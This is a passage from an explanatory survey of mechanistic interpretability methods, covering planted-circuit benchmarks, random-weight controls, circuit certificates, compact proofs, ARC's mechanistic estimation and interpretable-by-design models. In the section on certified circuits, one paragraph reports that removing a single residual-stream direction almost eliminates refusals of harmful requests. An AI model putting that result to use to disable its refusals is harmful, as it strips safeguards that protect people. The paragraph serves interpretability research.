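In one experiment, researchers removed transistors from a chip one at a time and checked whether it could still start three video games. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing some of the rest stopped only one game. These transistors perform simple operations such as adding bits, which one game may need and another may not, so none of them is a dedicated "Donkey Kong transistor".

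The experiment correctly showed that Donkey Kong needs certain transistors, but it would be a mistake to conclude that those transistors are specifically for running Donkey Kong. People can make the same mistake when they ablate an attention head and name it after the behaviour that disappears. Jonas and Kording knew that a good explanation would describe how the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and uses an arithmetic unit to change the numbers in its registers, but none of their analyses led to this description. They think removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation, which is one reason to study networks trained on a single task.

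### Networks with a planted algorithm

Researchers can build transformers whose algorithms are already known by using Tracr, a compiler that turns RASP programs into weights (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023). The compiler first lists the program's operations and works out every value that each variable can take. It then turns each operation into an MLP or an attention head, and arranges these in layers so that each value is computed before a later step uses it. Every variable gets its own coordinates in the residual stream.

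One program computes the fraction of letters so far that are *x*. For the input *xacx*, an MLP marks each *x*, giving 1, 0, 0, 1, and an attention head averages the marks up to and including each position, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The residual stream has 14 coordinates. Twelve encode the input, one holds the marks and one holds the averages.

Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a network to translate Tracr's weights back into programs. The network reproduced more than 30% of the programs exactly, and over 70% of its programs did the same thing as the originals. But weights this tidy are an easy test, so success on them is little evidence about ordinary networks, as with the Breakout network that Astra wrote.

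Lindner's team tried to make the compiled networks more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer coordinates. They trained the compressed networks to match the originals' outputs and the activations after each layer. A compressed sorting network still sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the original's. It apparently stored each item's destination as a single number, whereas the original had a separate coordinate for every possible destination. The compiled program therefore no longer described the compressed network exactly. The team regards tests on compiled networks as a "minimum bar" for a method.

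In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead trained networks to contain a chosen algorithm. They made the same interchange intervention on the algorithm and the network, and penalised the network when the outputs differed. This produced networks with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, but components outside the circuit trained to implement the algorithm could still affect the output.

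For example, suppose the algorithm computes 3x + 2, and the network adds up three components: A holds 3x + 2, B holds x, and C holds −x. For x = 1, the output is 5. Replacing A with its value for x = 4 gives 14, which matches the algorithm, and this works for every pair of inputs. But replacing B with its value for x = 4 gives 8, although B is supposed to be irrelevant. Perfect IIA for one set of components therefore doesn't show that the others have no effect on the output. Gupta's team also swapped the values of the other components during training and penalised any change in the output, which largely solved the problem.

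The resulting benchmark has 86 small transformers. The researchers used 16 of them to compare five methods for finding circuits. The best was ACDC, which tests connections one at a time and removes those that make little difference. Edge attribution patching, or EAP, is much faster because it estimates these effects from gradients, but it did poorly. A refinement called EAP-IG, which averages the gradients over several steps between two inputs, was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. ACDC was clearly better than an older method, subnetwork probing. Earlier comparisons, which relied mostly on circuits that people had found by hand, hadn't shown a clear difference between the two.

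There is some evidence that these results carry over to ordinary networks. The planted networks' weights are distributed much like those of ordinary networks, and when ACDC chose which components to remove, the planted networks' accuracy followed that of ordinary networks more closely than Tracr's did. However, the planted networks had unusually small gradients, perhaps because the team had trained them to perfect scores, and the small gradients may have put some gradient methods at a disadvantage. Each planted network is also tiny and does only one task, so a method that passes the benchmark may still fail on a language model, though one that fails the benchmark probably won't work there either.

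In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) used planted algorithms to calibrate a method before applying it to language models. The method estimates whether two networks share an algorithm without identifying it. It makes variants of each network by altering components outside the circuit, then checks whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. Its score is near 1 if this comparison can't tell the two networks apart.

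The researchers wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and trained 100 networks to run each. Networks running the same algorithm had high similarity scores. The four algorithms that sort the list averaged 0.43 with one another, but only 0.01 with the two that count. On a task of completing sentences with the right name, language models averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two. Other researchers had already found different circuits in the two families, so the calibration seems to have carried over to language models, although two Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models.

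### Networks with nothing to find

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and detected apparent brain activity. They had tested a very large number of small regions separately. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 10,000 tests on pure noise produce about 500 false alarms. The neuroscientists argued that people should correct for the number of tests. *Go Figure* (2025) notes that others often misquote the study as proof that brain scanning is unreliable in general.

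*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a similar control for neural networks, which is to run the analysis on a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so any analysis that finds a learned mechanism in it is mistaken. The researchers gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a randomly initialised BERT. Some of its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe could predict this better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests should remove the correlations, but the probe's success is harder to dismiss, because random layers scramble the words without erasing them and a probe can still learn to recognise words such as "awful".

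The remedy is to compare the trained network with randomised copies of it. If a researcher runs the same analysis on B copies, the probability of doing this well without training is estimated as

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 copies matches the trained network, p is 1/21, or 0.048, so 20 copies can be enough to meet the usual 5% standard.

Sentiment probes beat guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but their results were statistically indistinguishable at every layer from those of probes on 100 randomised networks. Part-of-speech probes could be distinguished from the randomised controls only at the middle layers. The other layers may still contain the information, but the probes don't show that training put it there.

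The choice of control also matters. In a test on Pythia, researchers used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of named places. As a control, they randomised the later layers but kept the trained embeddings. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance. Random layers lowered this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. If the researchers had randomised the embeddings too, they might have credited the later layers with information that was already in the embeddings.

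Interchange interventions need this control too, since researchers using flexible alignment maps have found algorithms even in untrained networks. But the control can't show which of two explanations of a trained network is right. Suppose a network copies its input x, which is 0 or 1, into two components, A and B, and outputs "A or B". Either copy is enough to produce the correct output. If a tester sets everything outside the proposed circuit to zero, then "A alone", "B alone" and "A and B together" all get perfect scores. Preferring the smallest circuit would rule out the only complete answer. Setting A to 1 when x is 0 is a better test. The output becomes 1, which "B alone" fails to predict, and the same change to B rules out "A alone".

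### Repeating the search

Another simple control is to search for the circuit again with slightly different data. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, did this with EAP-IG on GPT-2 and two versions of Llama with a billion weights. They drew 100 new datasets at random from the original examples, allowing repeats, and searched for a circuit with each. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either.

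The average overlap was 0.56, which means two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. Overlap was about 0.80 when the team paraphrased the prompts. Changing the method's settings had a much larger effect. On a task about years, one choice of settings gave a circuit in Llama with 28 connections, and another gave one with 10. Each circuit reproduced the model's answer on about 80% of inputs, but they shared only three connections.

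Some of this variation comes from the model itself. When Méloux and colleagues measured effects exactly in GPT-2, the effect of a typical connection varied from input to input by about half its average size. EAP's estimates varied by more than their average. The team tentatively suggests calling a circuit stable if its mean overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets. A stable circuit can still be wrong, because a biased method could return the same incorrect circuit every time.

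A better method can reduce the instability. EAP-IG combines gradients from several steps between two inputs, giving each step equal weight. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) instead weights each step by how far the activation moved. Across four models and three tasks, circuits from different samples overlapped about as much as before or, often, more.

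Rephrasing is a harder problem. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that tested whether GPT-2 matches verbs to their subjects. The prompts' sentence templates fell into two groups, whose circuits barely overlapped. This seems to conflict with the 0.80 for paraphrased prompts, but Méloux's team averaged over many prompts and did not paraphrase this task. Wu and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to find one circuit that covers a whole task, since people can phrase a task in countless ways. That would seriously limit explanations of where a network performs a task. The algorithm might still be the same, as when ten networks used the same program to find the most frequent symbol but ran it in different places.

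### How many interventions a claim needs

Even with a good method and stable results, researchers can only make a finite number of interventions. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, work out how many a claim requires. They call a testing procedure a certificate if it has at most a probability α of asserting a false claim, whatever the network's true mechanism. The number of interventions depends on D, the information distance between the network and the nearest mechanism that would make the claim false. If D is zero, no number of interventions is enough. If D is positive, a certificate that is sure to establish the claim eventually needs on average at least

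log(1/α) / D

interventions, where log is the natural logarithm. For α = 0.05 and D = 0.01, this is about 300.

To see where D comes from, suppose the claim is that swapping a certain set of components makes the output follow the source input more than 90% of the time. The true rate is 94%. The nearest mechanism that would falsify the claim has a rate of exactly 90%. Each successful swap is slightly more likely under the true mechanism, so it adds log(0.94/0.90), or 0.043, to the evidence. Each failure subtracts log(0.10/0.06), or 0.51. The average gain per swap is

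D = 0.94 × 0.043 − 0.06 × 0.51 ≈ 0.0102

The evidence has to reach log(20), or about 3.0, which takes at least 293 swaps on average.

Real tests cost more because the tester doesn't know the success rate in advance, or which set of components will pass. He and colleagues simulated such tests on a recurrent network, with 42 candidate sets and a threshold of 90%:

| True success rate of the best set | Minimum number of swaps | Median number needed |
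|---|---|---|
| 94% | 293 | 1,280 |
| 92% | 1,260 | 5,810 |
| 91% | 5,230 | 22,500 |

Halving the distance between the best estimate and the claimed threshold means the test needs about four times as many samples, so researchers can save a great deal of work by claiming slightly less than their best estimate.

The case where D is zero matters because it includes many claims based on behaviour. The team built a recurrent network and a feed-forward chain with the same output probabilities for every input when read after a fixed delay. No number of input-output trials at that delay can tell them apart. Recording a single internal unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

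Many researchers instead test their candidate sets on a fixed batch of prompts and report the best score. This has the same weakness as the salmon study, because with many candidates, one is likely to score well by luck. When the best set's true score in a language model was half a percentage point below the threshold, testing on 100 prompts led to a false claim 38% of the time, and testing on 2,000 prompts still did so 16% of the time. The team's certificate produced no false claims in 3,600 trials on such cases.

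### Same accuracy, different circuits

He and colleagues used these methods to find how many components carry the variable that determines a network's answer. They trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to track whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s. All 30 were perfectly accurate. The smallest set of units that passed the 90% threshold had two units in ten of the networks, three units in nineteen, and four units in the remaining one.

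They found similar variation in language models completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 small needed three attention heads for this task, while each of five retrained models with the same architecture needed two. The threshold alone doesn't explain the difference, since the best pair of heads in GPT-2 small succeeded only 47% of the time. But the retrained models also had a different training recipe, so the difference may not be due to chance alone. The five retrained models differ from one another only in their random starts, and at a threshold of 95%, two of them needed three heads instead of two.

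These differences concern the "where" of an explanation, so they don't by themselves establish that the networks run different algorithms.

The researchers then tested seven larger models, with 0.4 to 7.6 billion weights, on completing such sentences, recalling capital cities, and answering multiple-choice questions. For each, they searched for small sets of heads and estimated the sets' success rates in a pilot study. They recorded each claim and the number of swaps they expected it to need before the real test, which used new prompts. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 swaps per claim, and 89% of the swap counts fell within the predicted range. Every certified set also passed a test on a further sample of prompts.

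The success rate was high partly because the team registered only claims that the pilot study had supported, and ran only tests that they expected to have the resources for. The result shows that researchers can plan and complete such a test on a model with billions of weights, but not that 99% of published claims about circuits would pass.

Showing that no smaller set works takes far more computation, because every smaller set has to be ruled out. In a Qwen model with half a billion weights, certifying that some set of three heads is enough for recalling capitals took 100 swaps, while certifying that no pair is enough took about 114,000. The team established the exact number of heads needed in six of 16 combinations of model and task.

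### From a certified circuit to a certified algorithm

Each of these circuit certificates shows that a set of heads carries a variable, for prompts like those tested. In the sentence task, that variable is almost the answer itself. The team swapped the heads' outputs at the last word and checked whether the model then preferred the other name. In InterpBench's simplified version of the usual account of this task, one head detects the repeated name, another passes this information on, and a third raises the scores of the remaining names. A certificate that three heads are enough doesn't confirm any of these steps.

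The same is true of the team's result on refusals. They showed that, in five models, removing a single direction from the residual stream reduced the refusal rate for harmful requests from between 65% and 91% to at most 1.4%. This identifies what refusal depends on, but doesn't explain how the model recognises a harmful request.

To certify a whole algorithm, a researcher would need a separate claim for each step. With three steps, the researcher can keep the total risk of a false claim at 5% by allowing each step a third of it, which raises the minimum number of swaps per step by only about 37%. Choosing interventions that would expose a wrong algorithm is much harder than making these extra swaps. A certificate only protects against sampling error, so the false carry variable in Llama could pass with very few swaps. If a rival algorithm predicts the same result for every swap the researcher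 can make, the distance to it is zero, and only a different kind of experiment can rule it out.

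## Measuring how much an explanation leaves out

Interventions and certificates test particular claims about a network, so an explanation can pass all of these tests and still leave out much of what the network does. One way to measure how much is missing is to see what can be deduced from the explanation. Someone who fully understands a network should be able to deduce from its weights how often it is right, with much less work than trying every input.

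### Proving accuracy from an explanation

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on 151 small transformers trained to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each network had one attention head and no MLP. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

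The team first worked out how the networks do it. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to into the output. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4. For the input (60, 58, 20, 59), the head gives roughly 73% of its attention to 60, 21% to 59 and 6% to 58, so 60 gets the highest score. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and neither does the direct path, which carries the last number to the output, bypassing the head.

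To turn this reading into a proof, the researchers wrote programs that take a network's weights and return a lower bound on its accuracy. They proved that the bound holds for any weights, so a mistaken reading can make it too low to be useful but can't make it false. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

Both the bound and the length of a proof matter, because running the network on every input gives a perfect bound without any understanding, and a bound of 0% requires no work. The researchers tried 102 strategies between these extremes. One uses the network's simple structure to prove that the network is right on an input if it is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers. For (60, 58, 20, 59), these include (60, 58, 58, 59) and (60, 20, 20, 59). The number of cases to check is then on the order of 64³ instead of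 64⁴. The researchers made even shorter proofs by examining the parts of the network separately and assuming the worst about any combination they didn't check.

| Proof | Operations | Unexplained dimensions | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 2³⁰ | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 34 million | 2¹⁴ | 95.3% |
| Also treat parts separately | 2 million | 2¹³ | 70.2% |
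| The same, with a cruder way of adding worst cases | 2 million | 2¹³ | 34.9% |

The unexplained dimensions are the numbers someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour, if the proof's assumptions about its structure are right. With no explanation, there are 2³⁰ of them, because each of the 64⁴ inputs has 64 output scores. Proofs that used more of the team's understanding left fewer dimensions unexplained and tended to be shorter. The parts of a proof that the team couldn't shorten seemed to correspond to the parts of the network they didn't understand. For example, they knew that the head copies numbers, but not how its weights do this with so few dimensions, so they had to multiply out its weight matrices in full.

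*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs because they reward both accuracy and simplicity. There is some evidence that the bounds measure accuracy. Several proofs assume that the head's attention scores follow a single simple pattern. Among proofs of the same length, the bound was tighter for networks that fitted this pattern more closely, but even for the proof strategy with the clearest trend, the fit explained only 41% of the variation.

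The last two rows of the table show that the bound also depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof. Suppose one part of a network contributes 10 to the right answer in some cases and 0 in the others, while a second part does the opposite. The total is always 10, but adding the two parts' worst cases gives 0. The better proof avoids some of this loss by separating out the average effect that the two parts share. This doubled the proved accuracy without changing the network or making the proof noticeably longer. A low bound may therefore mean that the explanation is poor, or only that nobody has found a good way to use it.

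### What happened to small errors

Small unexplained errors caused the most trouble. In one proof, the team approximated the direct path and put a crude limit on the remaining error. Although the direct path barely affects the network's answers, the accuracy they could prove fell to 0.0003%. Tighter limits on the error raised it to 63%.

The same problem appeared in the attention scores. The pattern in which larger numbers get more attention is about 620 times stronger than the next strongest, so ignoring everything else should be safe. But the table of attention scores is a product of several matrices, and the researchers approximated each matrix separately to save the work of multiplying them out. They then had to assume that the small errors combined in the worst possible way. This made the limit on the total error orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the resulting bound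 on accuracy was worthless.

A hundred errors of size 1 could add up to 100, but if their signs are random and independent, their total is typically about 10. A worst-case proof has to allow for 100 unless someone can show that the errors mostly cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short way to show this, because the errors have no structure to describe. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens.

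### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center, a research group that helped fund the work on compact proofs, has adopted such estimates as its standard for explanations. It holds that explaining why a network performs well means producing a mechanistic estimate, a prediction of the network's accuracy deduced from its weights. The usual alternative is sampling, running the network on random inputs and assuming it performs similarly on the rest.

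The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the difference between sampling and mechanistic estimation with a network that outputs 1 on each of the first hundred inputs someone tries. Suppose there are 1,024 possible inputs and a rough analysis of the weights predicts an average output of 0. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimate would be 100/1,024, or about 0.1, because nothing in the analysis connects the hundred known outputs to the others. To justify a mechanistic estimate of 1, someone would have to find the reason in the weights that the other outputs are also 1.

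The word "mechanistic" has no formal definition. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, explains it as a ban on assuming that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour, whether in the whole network or in its parts. If two neurons are correlated on 100 samples, someone making a mechanistic estimate can't assume that they are correlated in general. The ban would exclude much of the evidence that researchers normally use, including interchange intervention accuracy measured on a random sample of swaps.

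The Center scores an estimate in two ways. It compares the estimate's squared error with that of sampling that uses the same amount of computation. It also counts the coincidences the explanation leaves unexplained, a method it calls surprise accounting.

### A network with ten weights

In January 2026, amid a dispute over whether full explanation is worth pursuing, the Alignment Research Center released a set of neural networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights as test cases. The Center's *AlgZoo* describes three of them in detail. All three are recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution.

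The smallest has two neurons and reads two numbers, so the second-largest is simply the smaller one. The researchers' analysis also led them to a hand-built version that is always right. It starts with both neurons at 0 and updates them after each input x:

new h₁ = ReLU(x − h₁ + h₂)

new h₂ = ReLU(−x + h₁ − h₂)

At the end, the score for position 0 is h₁ − h₂, and the score for position 1 is h₂ − h₁. Take the input (3, 1):

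1. After the 3, the neurons hold (3, 0).
2. After the 1, the first neuron computes ReLU(1 − 3) = 0 and the second computes ReLU(−1 + 3) = 2, so they hold (0, 2).
3. The scores are −2 and 2, so the network picks position 1, which holds the smaller number.

For any two inputs x₀ and x₁, the neurons' final values are ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁). The small distance network described at the start has the same two values in the opposite order. It adds them to get the distance, while this network subtracts them to determine which input is smaller.

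The trained network has the same pattern of positive and negative weights but less tidy values. Let D be the score for position 1 minus the score for position 0, which should be positive when x₀ is larger. In the hand-built network, D is always 2(x₀ − x₁). In the trained one, it is

D = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

where a₀ and a₁ are positive but take different values in six wedge-shaped regions of the plane of possible inputs. In four of the regions, it is enough to know which coefficient is larger. For instance, if x₀ > x₁ > 0 and a₀ > a₁, then D must be positive. In the other two regions, the coefficients are equal to within about one part in 2,048, so the network can only be wrong when the two inputs are almost the same.

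The error rate follows from geometry. The correct boundary is the line x₀ = x₁. The network's boundary is tilted away from it by about 1/4,096 of a radian on each side of the origin. Normally distributed inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction, so the share of inputs between the two boundaries is

(2 × 1/4,096) / 2π ≈ 1/13,000

This is very close to the measured error rate. The calculation takes only a few operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

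### Counting coincidences

To use surprise accounting, the researchers count the facts about the weights that their explanation relies on. A fact that had a one-in-two chance of being true costs one bit, and a fact with a chance of one in 2,048 costs 11 bits. For the ten-weight network, the explanation relies on:

- the signs of the ten weights, and whether each of the four weights between the neurons is larger or smaller than 1 in size (14 bits);
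- which coefficient is larger in each of four regions (4 bits);
- the near-equality of the coefficients in the other two regions (22 bits).

The total is 40 bits. Any difference between the estimated and true accuracy would add to this, but here it is close to zero.

The researchers then compare the total with how selective the training was. If training in effect picked one network out of 2⁴⁰, we should expect 40 bits of coincidence, and a total of 40 leaves nothing to explain. A total well above that would mean the explanation treats some facts as coincidences when they have a common cause. The Center considers 40 bits plausible for this network, because training probably had to make the two pairs of coefficients nearly equal. But nobody has measured the selectivity directly, so the judgement that this network is fully understood is partly a guess.

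The same region-by-region analysis would fail on a much deeper network. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so the explanation would soon need more bits than it takes to write down all the weights. The number of bits in the weights is also an upper limit on how selective training could have been.

The next network has four neurons, 32 weights and an accuracy of 98.5% on lists of three numbers. The team used approximate symmetries to avoid checking every region, and their estimate was about as efficient as sampling. They think they more or less understand the network, though they are less sure than with the smaller one. A hand-built version reached 99.99% accuracy.

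### A network with 432 weights

The third network reads ten numbers, has 16 neurons, and is right 95.3% of the time. It has too many regions to analyse one by one, so the researchers looked for neurons with a recognisable meaning and found five. The table shows what each holds partway through a list that begins 2, 5, 3, 1:

| Neuron | What it approximately holds | Value after 2, 5, 3, 1 |
|---|---|---|
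| 2 | The largest number before the latest one | 5 |
| 4 | How much the latest number raised the maximum | 0 |
| 7 | The maximum so far, minus the latest number | 4 |
| 6 | The same, ignoring the second most recent number | 4 |
| 1 | The same, ignoring the third most recent number | 2 |

(The maximum never goes below 0, even if all the inputs are negative.)

The researchers derived these descriptions from the weights. Neuron 2's new value is the sum of the old values of neurons 2 and 4, and neuron 4 computes ReLU(x − old neuron 2 − old neuron 4). Their sum is therefore the running maximum. After the 2, neurons 2 and 4 hold 0 and 2, and after the 5, they hold 2 and 3.

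Neurons 6 and 1 hold "leave-one-out" maxima, which help find the second-largest number. Leaving out the 3 keeps the maximum at 5, so neuron 6 holds the same value as neuron 7. Leaving out the 5 lowers the maximum to 3, so neuron 1 holds 2 less than neuron 7. The maximum drops only when the largest number is left out, and the new maximum is the second-largest number.

The researchers built a 22-neuron network by hand that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and is right 99% of the time. This shows that the method works, but not that the trained network uses it. The trained network has only 16 neurons, and the researchers couldn't match most of them to neurons in the hand-built one. The descriptions of the first five neurons are approximate, and the errors matter more for the neurons with more complicated descriptions. Most of the other 11 have dense connections that are hard to read.

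The Center calls the explanation incomplete mainly because the researchers couldn't use it to estimate the network's accuracy adequately. The hand-built network errs on about 1% of lists and the trained one on 4.7%, so anyone who assumed the clean algorithm fully explained the trained network would miss most of its mistakes.

It is hard to estimate the network's accuracy more efficiently than by sampling. One run of the network takes about 2,900 multiplications, and 100 runs usually give the accuracy to within about two percentage points. The Center has challenged other researchers to estimate the accuracy equally well from the weights, using the same amount of computation. To rule out lucky guesses, it suggests averaging the squared error over many copies of the network with noise added to the weights. It says success would be a major breakthrough.

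Readers soon offered partial explanations. One reader fitted the activations of neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 well with a formula based on the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest appeared, but acknowledged that this explanation was far from complete by the Center's standard.

Keane, another reader, found that the network was always right if he set every input except the largest two to zero. He also found that it represents the answer differently depending on which of the two comes first. Once you know which neurons are active at each step, the whole run reduces to a single linear calculation for each pair of positions. For lists where the largest number comes first, three directions in this calculation account for 94% to 98% of the variance in the output scores.

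This analysis is substantial, but its calculation takes only the two largest numbers as input. The network makes no mistakes when the other eight are zero, so its mistakes must depend on those eight numbers, which the analysis leaves out. The analysis also needs a separate calculation for each of the 90 ordered pairs of positions, which makes it closer to the region-by-region method than to a short algorithm. When asked for a mechanistic estimate based on it, Keane described further progress but did not provide a full solution. As of early December 2026, nobody, human or AI, appears to have published one.

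### Estimates for random networks

The Center has had more success with networks that haven't been trained. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) compares the plan to a proof by induction. Networks with random weights are the base case, and the much harder inductive step is to update the estimate as training changes the weights.

For a single neuron, the estimate is exact and doesn't require running the neuron. Suppose x and y are independent standard normal inputs and the neuron computes ReLU(3x + 4y). Then 3x + 4y is also normally distributed, with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. The average of ReLU over a standard normal variable is 0.399, so the neuron's average output is 5 × 0.399, or about 2.0.

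After one ReLU layer, the activations are no longer normally distributed. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) handle this by tracking cumulants, numbers that summarise a distribution. First-order cumulants are means, second-order ones are variances and covariances, and higher-order ones measure how far the distribution departs from a normal one. The method starts with the input's cumulants and approximates those of each layer in turn. In a wide network, each neuron sums many activations, which brings the sums close to a normal distribution, so a few orders are enough for a good approximation.

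The researchers proved that, for a fixed depth and a high enough target precision, their best method is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers networks with polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU. With 256 neurons per layer, the method was about 1,000 times more efficient than sampling for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times more efficient for four. With eight layers, the version that tracked fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling.

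The cumulant method's advantage over sampling was greatest for rare events. In one test, the team estimated how often an output would exceed a high threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. Sampling with that many runs is useless for events rarer than about one in 5,700, because the sample usually contains none of them. The cumulant method had a relative error below 30% even for events a hundred times rarer.

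Depth remains a serious problem. In June 2026, the Alignment Research Center and the competition platform AIcrowd opened a contest to find better estimates for random networks by any method. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says that the Center expects the best methods to avoid sampling entirely. The next round used networks with 32 layers, and AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods tended to be variants of sampling. According to *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a participant's survey of the published entries, the gain from the organisers' third-order cumulant method shrank from a factor of 46 at depth 4 to an unstable 1.3 at depth 32. A simpler version that tracked only the first two moments had about 40 times the squared error of plain sampling. Several teams got more out of the cumulant calculations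 by using them to improve a sampling method. For the second phase, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower to give cumulant methods a better chance.

The Center's matching sampling principle is a conjecture that, roughly, every network has an explanation that lets a mechanistic method estimate the network's average output at least as well as sampling can with the same amount of computation. The explanation can be no longer than a fixed multiple of the network's size. The contest results don't refute the conjecture, since a better method for deep networks may exist.

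Sampling's squared error after N runs is proportional to 1/N, so adding up the squared errors for N = 1, 2, 3, … gives a sum that grows without limit. The researchers had also hoped to prove a stronger conjecture, that some mechanistic method is always accurate enough to keep the corresponding sum finite. In December 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample, which they checked with the proof assistant Lean. It disproves one version of the conjecture and makes the main version very likely false. The counterexample doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, but the researchers lost a possible way to replace the informal word "mechanistic" with a precise condition.

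### Does an explanation have to predict accuracy?

The Center's researchers want explanations that an algorithm can use to make estimates. They don't expect a person to follow these explanations, which could be as long and as hard to read as the network itself. This standard differs from what most people mean by understanding a network. For example, the cumulant method predicts the average output of a network with random weights very well, even though such a network hasn't learned any algorithm that a person could recognise.

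An accurate estimate of one number is also easy to fake, because the explanation could just contain the answer. Flexible alignment maps that store an answer for every swap have a similar problem. The Center therefore requires one explanation to support good estimates for many randomly chosen questions about the network. Compact proofs avoid the problem differently, because the program must derive its bound from the weights and is valid for every network of the same design.

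An explanation can also be true and useful without letting anyone estimate the network's accuracy. The pizza formula for modular addition predicts that, with only one circle left, the network will fail on numbers at opposite points. This prediction is more specific than an overall accuracy, and researchers confirmed it by running the network. The description of neurons 2 and 4 as a running maximum follows from their weights, and researchers could test it further by changing the neurons' activations.

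Still, estimating accuracy requires working out what the noise in a network does, which the other methods can miss. A researcher can describe the orderly part of a network and dismiss the rest as noise, as the team did with the small terms in the attention scores of the networks that find the largest number. The test is most informative for a network that makes mistakes. If a network is always right, any correct algorithm for the task predicts its accuracy perfectly, even one the network doesn't use.

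The Center mainly hopes to estimate how often a powerful AI system would do something catastrophic, even if nobody has seen it happen. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Observing it once by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each probability from about a million runs and multiply the results. A person could understand this explanation, and it is valuable because it also supports the estimate. But multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the conditions are independent, which might be hard to establish from the weights of a real system.

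For most other purposes, the estimate works better as a test of completeness than as part of the definition of an explanation. Someone who says that two neurons keep a running maximum should be able to show what happens when those neurons change, but explaining the whole 432-weight network also requires saying why it gets about one list in twenty wrong.

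## Training networks so that their algorithm can be read

Because even a network with 432 weights can be hard to explain after training, some researchers restrict networks before or during training so that people can read their algorithms.

### The case for transparent models

Cynthia Rudin made the best-known argument for avoiding post hoc explanations in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2018). She argues that such an explanation can't match its model everywhere, because an explanation that did could replace the model. If an explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and a judge or doctor may not know which cases those are. Rudin recommends using models that people can read directly, such as short lists of rules. She also argues that this doesn't usually reduce accuracy, at least when the data consist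 of meaningful variables such as a person's age and number of previous convictions.

Successful algorithmic explanations partly support her view. For example, after MIPS extracted a provably correct program from the binary-addition network, the network was no longer needed to add binary numbers.

The usual reply is that for many tasks, nobody has a transparent model that performs as well as a neural network. Even for recognizing handwritten digits, comparing each image with the average image of each digit is much less accurate than using a small trained network. The gap is far larger for writing essays or code, where no readable set of rules comes close to a language model. People will use these networks anyway, so someone has to explain them.

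Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that a language model can be made transparent without a large loss in performance. Their company, Guide Labs, trained a language model with eight billion weights, Steerling-8B, which has an extra layer of human-readable concepts just before its output. The score for each possible next token is an exact sum, so a user can see how much each concept contributed. On average, the model's benchmark results are within about 10% of those of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. But the sum covers only the last step and doesn't explain how the transformer underneath computes which concepts are present, so Steerling-8B's explanations aren't algorithmic.

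### Transformers with discrete variables

In *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), Friedman, Wettig and Chen tried to make the whole computation readable. They restricted a transformer so that a fixed procedure can convert its trained weights into a program. Each variable takes one of a limited set of values, and each component learns which variables to read. The program matches the network by construction, though it isn't necessarily short or easy to follow.

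*Weights to Code* builds on this design with the Discrete Transformer, whose variables can be any numbers. Each component keeps its output separate by appending it as a new variable instead of adding it to a shared residual stream. An attention head can only copy a number from one position, and each small MLP computes one new number from two existing ones. The final output is a weighted sum of the variables.

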